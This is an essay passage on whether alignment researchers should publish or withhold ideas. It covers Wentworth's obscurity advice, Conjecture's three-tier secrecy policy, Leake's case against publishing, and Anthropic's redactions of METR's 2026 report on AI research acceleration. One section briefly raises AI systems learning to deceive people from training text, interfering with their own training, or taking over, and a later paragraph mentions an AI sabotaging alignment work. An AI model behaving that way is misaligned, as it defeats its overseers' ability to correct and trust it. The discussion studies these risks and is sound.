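The theory that motivated the work was iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for combining many AI systems that imitate people into a more capable system that is still safe. According to Ngo, the engineering separated from this theory almost immediately, and the engineering, not the theory, advanced AI. He also thinks that the field has come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, Byrnes's pioneers haven't needed the obscure literature yet. But this is only weak evidence for Wentworth's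 model, because we would see the same thing whether engineers overlooked the theory or had no use for it.

DeepMind's early response to language models is better evidence. Ngo recalls that the company paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's GPT-1 and even GPT-2, although both models were public and worked. Its most senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms mattered, and thought that an AI needed a body, at least a simulated one, to become generally intelligent. A leading lab that paid so little attention to a rival's working models could also overlook an essay about abstraction.

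Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, changed DeepMind's view of language models after joining from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he couldn't tell his new colleagues. He urged them to take language models seriously, and in 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Wentworth had expected colleagues to keep secrets for fear of damaging their reputations, but Irving redirected DeepMind's research without disclosing any. People who build AI listened to his advice about which ideas were worth their time. Other alignment researchers now have similar jobs, so an idea can reach AI companies even if it circulates only within the alignment community.

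Researchers can also find it harder than Wentworth suggests to tell what kind of research they are doing. In a comment on Ngo's history, a researcher reported that about half of the safety benchmarks his team had tested were highly correlated with general capabilities. The correlation suggests that progress on safety is often hard to separate from progress on capabilities in practice, though it doesn't prove that working on those benchmarks speeds up AI.

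Chain-of-thought prompting is one idea that people did keep quiet. It means asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often improves the answer. Anyone with access to a model can try it in a minute, so it has almost no theory-practice gap. Ngo says that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise it widely, apparently for fear of speeding up AI. Others found the idea anyway, and a commenter who had urged the open research group EleutherAI to show the same restraint wasn't sure that the restraint had made any difference or would be worth repeating.

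### When the reader is a machine

A commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out in 2022 that language models could take in even the writing that few people have time to read. Companies train these models on huge collections of text from the internet, which may include alignment forums. The commenter thought that this was usually good, because it could make future AI systems better at alignment research, but that some of the text might also help them learn to deceive people.

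Wentworth thought this would make very little difference. He argued that an AI capable of taking over the world could come up with the ideas itself, and that a little training text wouldn't dissuade it if it already had a strong motive to take over. Another commenter worried about an earlier stage, when an AI might be clever enough to interfere with its own training but not to foresee the consequences. A third asked whether some texts might lead to dangerous language models a few months sooner.

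Wentworth's answer doesn't address that last question. An AI far too weak to take over the world could still find a useful theorem in an old forum post and help an engineer apply it. Someone else in the thread had mentioned a version of this danger, in which an adversary uses AI to search a researcher's old blog posts.

AI companies are now trying to automate research. Ngo writes that Anthropic has pushed hard over the past year to automate alignment research, and argues that an AI good at this will be good at capabilities research too. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI, replied with the case for going ahead, which is that each generation of AI could help people make the next one safe, provided it is useful enough and doesn't sabotage the work.

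Automation could greatly reduce the work of reading and testing obscure theory. Suppose that one theoretical idea in a thousand would improve a language model, and that each takes an engineer six months to test. Testing all thousand would take 500 years of work, so it makes sense to wait for somebody else's demo. If an AI system could run each test in a day, a hundred copies could test them all in ten days, making it practical for a company to try ideas that nobody has recommended.

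These numbers are invented. Many theoretical ideas also need further insights and missing components, which AI can't supply as easily. Testing a bad interpretation of a theorem a thousand times won't reveal that a better one would have worked. Results precise enough to turn into code will lose the protection of obscurity first, while vague frameworks may keep it for much longer.

Publishing an idea matters most while AI systems can recognise and apply it but can't yet invent it. Before that stage, they are unlikely to find and use obscure work. After it, a company's AI can come up with the idea itself, so withholding the essay achieves little. Theorists can't tell in advance how long the middle stage will last, and everything they have already posted will still be available when it begins. Staying obscure, as Wentworth advised, helps only against readers who choose what to read by the author's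 reputation.

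## What does secrecy cost alignment research?

Wentworth would let theorists publish most of their work as long as they stay obscure. One commenter thought this plan was self-defeating, because research that nobody cares about can't help with alignment either. The commenter didn't expect to build a safe AGI alone, so the research would matter only if whoever built AGI knew about it and used it. Even if the commenter joined that project, the work would first have to be well known enough to attract money and talent.

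Obscurity also makes it harder to find people to continue the research. Although a theory in principle needs to be well known only among alignment researchers, the commenter wanted a much larger alignment community, and much of the talent is elsewhere in computer science. Many of those people, like the commenter, are partly motivated by fame and status, which are hard to offer in a field that depends on being ignored.

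### Can the right readers find obscure work?

Wentworth replied that people who know what to look for will find the work even if it isn't popular. Anyone who thinks carefully about how an alignment scheme might fail will ask certain questions, such as whether an AI's values will drift over time. Engineers just pushing towards AGI are much less likely to ask them. He admitted that a growing alignment community would help its ideas spread, which weakens the "nobody cares" model. Some steps would also need many people to do incremental work, such as matching concepts to their representations inside a trained neural network. But he thought only the tools for this work had to become popular, and some of the theory could stay obscure.

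Byrnes had used almost the same argument against Wentworth. The argument favours publication only if alignment researchers and AGI pioneers are looking for different things. That is plausible for value drift, which an engineer may ignore until something goes wrong, but much less plausible for abstraction, since Wentworth had conceded that a pioneer would probably want his work on it.

The commenter accepted that interested people could find obscure research, but could imagine a group that would use alignment research only if it were famous, and would otherwise build an unsafe AGI. Such a group might be too badly run to succeed anyway. Still, more people might take the danger seriously if alignment were a respected field.

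They also disagreed about how many people the theory needed. The commenter already had a list of open problems and thought that about ten people could work on them, though the number of problems might grow. Fame would help attract "the very best 10 people". A later phase might combine the theory with neuroscience, machine learning experiments or hardware engineering, and would probably need many newcomers.

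The commenter accepted that publishing might help capabilities research, but thought an AGI based on theoretical insight was more likely to turn out well than one built by trial and error, even if it arrived sooner. The commenter was "by no means confident" about this, but if it is right, a leak has a benefit that Wentworth's rules leave out.

### The case for working mostly in the open

Another commenter had considered going "full paranoid mode" and mostly decided against it. This commenter thought early alignment researchers would help cause a catastrophe in a significant minority of possible futures. But any solution would probably come from a group, even if a small one, and working privately would massively hamper collaboration. It would also make the community look weird, put off good recruits and leave most researchers struggling to support themselves, since they would have no work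 to show. The commenter thought the most likely disaster was that a company or government would build AGI without adequate safeguards, either because no solution existed or because it hadn't heard of one. So the commenter would publish almost everything and withhold only a clear path to more powerful AI.

Secrecy can also attract the attention it is meant to avoid. The same commenter quoted a story about Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who wrote to Stalin during the Second World War urging him to build an atomic bomb. Flerov pointed out that papers on nuclear fission, an extremely popular subject, had suddenly disappeared from American, British and German journals. It isn't clear that Stalin read the letter. But an alignment researcher who posts every month and then goes silent after a breakthrough could give a similar signal. A group that withholds most of its work from the start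 avoids this problem, but its secrecy then has the other drawbacks even for results that were never dangerous.

MIRI expected many of these drawbacks. Soares admitted that its policy would hurt collaboration with outsiders working on the same problems, and called this "a real cost and not worth dismissing". He mainly suggested that they get in touch or consider joining MIRI. With fewer joint projects, MIRI would have fewer chances to learn who worked well with its staff. Visitors and remote researchers would give less useful feedback, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

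These drawbacks were the reason MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and no longer saw outreach as its main strength, so the drawbacks seemed acceptable. An unknown theorist is in a much worse position, with no colleagues to share private work with and often no evidence of ability except published work.

### Keeping secrets inside a company

A company has to decide which employees to tell as well as what to publish. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* came out on 29 July 2022, after feedback from Wentworth, Byrnes, Yudkowsky and others. It has three tiers:

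- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know, such as the staff of Conjecture and of another alignment organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

Every secret or private project has an access document that records who may know about it and which details they may discuss more widely. A coordinator, initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, knows about all these projects. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. It can become private only if the coordinator and every member agree. Making a private project public requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Wentworth as one of these outsiders.

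Conjecture is stricter than Wentworth about ideas that are already public. Its employees are not allowed to reveal even the company's interest in a published technique for training networks faster, since that could draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture divides its staff because each additional person makes a secret harder to keep. If 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 0.99^30, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. These figures assume that one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely.

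Smaller groups help, but less than they might seem to. If only five people know a secret and each is 95% reliable, it has a 77% chance of staying secret. If six teams of five each guard a different secret, the chance that all six survive is still 21%, but one careless employee can give away only one of them.

Secrecy limits how much colleagues can help each other. Conjecture thought that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only when people share them, and that sharing helps a company avoid doing the same work twice. Yet ideally, an employee outside the secret projects wouldn't even know how many there were. In one of Conjecture's examples, somebody at an informal gathering mentions a great idea related to an employee's secret project. The employee may listen but can't discuss the project, even if they might never get another chance to talk.

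Conjecture also worried that secrecy would isolate its employees, many of whom were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues, largely by talking about work. A lonely or stressed employee is more likely to leak, so Conjecture considered giving people some open projects alongside their secret ones, or letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a project. It promised neither, and preferred not to employ people who found secrets hard to keep. That preference makes recruitment harder in a field already short of people.

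A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, warned that decisions would be slow. Asking trusted outsiders might take months instead of days, so the commenter suggested they agree in advance to answer within, say, a month. The coordinator could also hold up every team that wanted to bring in a collaborator. And if Leahy was the only person who knew all the secrets, he would have nobody to help him think through the company's whole strategy, so the commenter suggested that two people should know everything.

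Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. If each member of a team has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to release it, everyone would agree 59% of the time in a team of five, but only 12% of the time in a team of 20.

These were mostly predictions, since Conjecture was only starting to try the policy. It also hoped that employees wouldn't have to negotiate each secret or feel awkward about keeping it, and that two organisations with similar rules could talk more freely. That last benefit depends on other groups adopting such rules. Kosoy had asked for shared rules in 2020, and an independent researcher can't create them alone.

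### Should researchers stop publishing ideas about AI?

In May 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went much further than Wentworth, arguing that basically every idea about AI is potentially dangerous to spread and that trusted alignment researchers should discuss such ideas only in private. Leake reasoned that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, with far more resources, and that even a good alignment design may be only a few changes away from an unsafe one. Leake wanted researchers to ask whether a result helped alignment more than capabilities, and thought the answer was almost never yes.

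Leake admitted that there was no infrastructure for sharing research privately. Until there was, Leake thought researchers should keep their ideas to themselves, and those who found this too difficult could stop thinking about AI and play the video game *Factorio*. Secrecy would make alignment harder to solve, but Leake thought it would still improve the chance of solving it before AGI arrived, because alignment needs more sequential work.

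In the comments, Leake sounded less absolute, saying the aim was to make people weigh the effects before publishing. Leake also generally approved of publishing research on which goals an AI should have, rather than how to make it pursue them, and gave decision theory and infra-Bayesianism as examples. So even this very strict position allows some of the theory that Wentworth would publish.

One reply was that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". Soares had reported almost the opposite, that MIRI's researchers thought more freely when they worked in private. Both could be right, because MIRI's researchers had colleagues to talk to, while many of Leake's readers would have nobody to talk to.

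In another reply, the researcher Leo Gao said he thought people overestimate how often they have ideas that would help capabilities. Ideas are plentiful, and the valuable part is knowing which ones are correct. Gao thought fear was already harming discussion of alignment, and would do more harm if it stopped people from thinking about capabilities at all. Another commenter added that people who are too scared to test an idea may keep overestimating it. Secrecy can then preserve the fear that led to it, which is a good reason for Wentworth's advice to test a worrying idea privately on a small problem.

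A third commenter said that at least ten times as many people seemed to be working on capabilities as on safety. The commenter argued that if safety researchers were equally able and all switched to capabilities, they would speed that work up by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing and this slowed their own work by half, the loss would be much larger.

Suppose AGI is ten years away. If publishing speeds up capabilities research by the full 10%, AGI arrives in about 9.1 years, and safety researchers get 9.1 years of work done. If they publish nothing and work half as fast, they get five years' worth of work done in the ten years. Publishing is then better unless it at least doubles the pace of capabilities research. But the commenter assumed the 50% slowdown. If secrecy slows safety research by only 5%, secrecy is better when publishing would speed up capabilities research by a little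 over 5% or more. Someone else pointed to RLHF as evidence that safety research can have an effect out of proportion to its size.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge criticised the concept of the infohazard in an essay that a LessWrong post linked to in December 2023. One reader disagreed because solving alignment seemed more like an engineering project than a field of research. A project needs only the useful facts, rather than everything a field would try to find out. Small groups often complete very large projects, such as compilers and game engines, so a small group might also solve alignment in private.

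The comparison leaves out how much a private project can take from public work. A small team can build a compiler partly because it can read decades of published compiler research. One closed alignment group could likewise read what everyone else posts, but if every group followed Leake's advice, there would be little to read. The compiler team can also test its work on ordinary programs, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a powerful AI is safe. A closed group could therefore misunderstand the problem for years without anyone noticing.

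### What Anthropic withheld from outsiders

A different reader in the same discussion suggested calling dangerous ideas "trade secrets", because people outside the alignment community would take that term more seriously. At an AI company, dangerous ideas and trade secrets can be hard to tell apart. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

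METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI doing research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

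METR listed the kinds of evidence that were redacted, but outsiders couldn't check how METR had weighed that evidence. This matters because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on how soon AI might repeatedly improve itself, noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had to rely on the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

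An earlier report shows how much a private version can differ from a public one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version had much less reason to suspect this.

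Publishing the redacted details of how Anthropic divides its computing power, or of where AI helps its researchers most, could also have shown rivals what to copy. Those rivals have the staff and computers to act on such details quickly, so the gap between theory and practice would give little protection. Wentworth's "keep it to yourself" model would support withholding the details from the public. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

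The British House of Commons committee on business and technology asked Anthropic for the full text of a redacted METR report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that Anthropic could let Parliament examine the material without making it public.

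This would resemble Conjecture's middle tier, and each extra reader would add some risk of a leak. If a dozen people read the report and each had a 99% chance of keeping it confidential, there would be an 89% chance that it stayed confidential. Anthropic has to weigh that risk against leaving Parliament to take METR's word for how fast AI is improving.
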